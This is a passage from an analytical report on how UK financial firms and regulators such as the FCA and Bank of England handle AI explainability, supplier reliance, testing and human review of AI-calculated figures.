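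Of the 105 firms, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy or set of principles, but only about half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Unlike a policy, which a firm can write once, monitoring requires staff to keep checking outputs against a reference.

Tech Monitor reported that in the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. Understanding was weakest in firms that relied on outside suppliers.

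For large language models, the claim of complete understanding by 34% of firms is hard to take literally. These firms either used simpler models or meant something less demanding, such as knowing what a system is for and how well it performs. Some firms that reported partial understanding may have known just as much but applied a higher standard. Neither answer shows whether a firm could reconstruct a figure on request.

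Reliance on suppliers has since grown. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of AI systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms considered highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53%. About a third of firms (34%) said limited transparency held back their use of outside AI. If firms still understand supplier-provided systems least, their understanding of highly material systems may have declined. However, part of the rise in the supplier share could be due to a change in which firms answered.

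The regulators warn against comparing years directly, because the respondents and the questions changed. They also present the results as evidence about the participating firms only. The 105 firms volunteered, and those with well-run AI programs may have been more willing to answer a long questionnaire from their own regulators. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for a result near 50%.

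*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) by CCAF, a research center at Cambridge University, extends this kind of survey to other countries and to financial authorities. It includes a contribution from the Bank for International Settlements on Project Noor, which concerns the explainability of AI models.

### What firms told the FCA about opaque systems

In 2025 the FCA asked for views on AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI systems in real use with the regulator's support. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports the opinions given in 67 responses, not the FCA's own. Only 15 responses came from firms the FCA regulates. The other 52 came from consultancies, technology companies, universities, trade associations and others, some of which sell AI systems or advice about them.

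Respondents said that firms hesitated to use AI because a lack of explainability made decisions difficult to verify and audit. They were particularly concerned about suppliers. A firm may have to show how a system reached a decision, but its supplier may be unable or unwilling to describe the algorithm, its known biases or its margin of error. Some suppliers also update large models without users noticing, so a firm may be using a different model from the one it tested. Some respondents said that firms tended to use only internal models for this reason, which is hard to reconcile with the growth in outside systems a year later. Firms may have overcome their reluctance under commercial pressure, or those that answered may have been more cautious than most.

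A stored calculation would let a bank check a growth rate from a supplier's agent, but not a credit score from a supplier that keeps its method secret.

Some respondents argued that strong, consistent results might provide enough assurance even if nobody could explain step by step how a system works. Others pointed out that a system can behave very differently in use than in validation. They also could not say what result would be good enough, including whether a firm should accept 90% accuracy or require 95%, and whether an AI system should match the people it replaces or clearly beat them. For 10,000 loan applications, 90% accuracy means 1,000 wrong predictions, while 95% means 500.

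A few respondents noted that firms usually evaluate models individually but increasingly use several in a chain, where errors accumulate. If three models are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 94% of the time.

The FCA planned to test systems with two groups of about five to ten firms each, starting in October 2025. It promised to publish an evaluation at the end of the roughly 12-month process. Observing systems in use could provide better evidence than firms' opinions, but so few volunteers could not represent the whole industry.

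### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

On October 19, 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good practices and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision of firms, its discussions with industry and its testing schemes. Supervisors can ask a firm for documents, which gives the FCA a view of practice that a survey lacks. But the examples don't show how common each practice is, and firms that volunteer for a testing scheme are unlikely to be the worst run.

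LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, identifies three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. These correspond to duties firms already have. Explanation, testing and record-keeping can support all three but are not listed as separate areas.

Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and to be ready to produce evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations. A calculation trace would be useful evidence if the FCA asked how an agent worked out what a customer could afford to repay. This is an inference from the advice, not a requirement to store a formula for every figure.

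The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). A firm that can see an AI-written figure only through its supplier's software may lose the explanation of how it was calculated if the contract ends. It could reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of the inputs and operations.

A statement on agentic AI followed in November. *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reported that firms must communicate transparently. A firm could probably meet this expectation with a short, plain explanation, without disclosing the calculation.

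Reactions to the October publication differed. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, welcomed it as a reminder that firms need clear accountability and proper controls. He thought controls should depend on how AI is used and were especially important where it informs decisions with serious financial consequences for customers. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

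Rundle's criticism is persuasive for calculated figures. A compliance officer deciding whether to keep an agent's inputs for one year or seven, or whether to review every ratio or one in 100, needs more than a general instruction to have good governance. But many respondents to the 2025 consultation who wanted guidance on how current expectations apply to AI did not specify where it would help, the FCA noted, which makes that guidance harder to write. Detailed instructions would also become outdated quickly, and might require the same records for a rough internal estimate as for a loan decision.

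Uncertainty about the standard may not protect a firm that falls short of it. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement because the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms. Such failings need not involve wrong figures, so these firms' calculations were not necessarily unreliable.

### Officials' doubts about human review

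Many firms deal with an unreliable AI system by having a person approve its output, known as keeping a human in the loop. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, questioned this safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that they considered it more important to retain overall accountability. Their doubts matter in Britain because most firms there use AI agents to support a person's decision and so depend on that person's judgment.

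The volume of work is one reason to share these doubts. Suppose a lender's agent calculates 10,000 affordability ratios a day. The students who checked short math solutions took about a minute per solution. At that pace, reviewing every ratio would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days. Three reviewers would have less than nine seconds per ratio, enough to see whether it looked unusual but hardly enough to open the borrower's accounts.

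Accountability puts responsibility on someone who controls the whole process. A senior manager at the lender could have staff recalculate 100 ratios a day from the original accounts, set an error rate at which the agent must stop, and investigate complaints. The staff would have time to check the inputs and the formula properly, but they would cover only one ratio in 100, so most individual errors would still enter lending decisions. The lender would have good reason to keep a careful human review for large loans as well.

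Holding someone responsible after a loss does not correct the figures that led to it. Ina Drew was in charge of JPMorgan's chief investment office throughout. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013) lists her as its former head when she testified in March 2013. Accountability prevents errors only if it leads managers to pay for testing and listen to people who find faults before anything goes wrong.

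British managers may also not know what they are accountable for. They must take "reasonable steps" to control their part of the business, and a few respondents to the FCA consultation said the vagueness of this phrase slowed decisions about AI because managers feared personal consequences. One firm said AI was expected to be perfect or nearly perfect, even where it already did better than a person could. A manager who kept the agent's calculations, the results of the daily sample and a note of what staff did about each error could at least show which steps the firm had taken.
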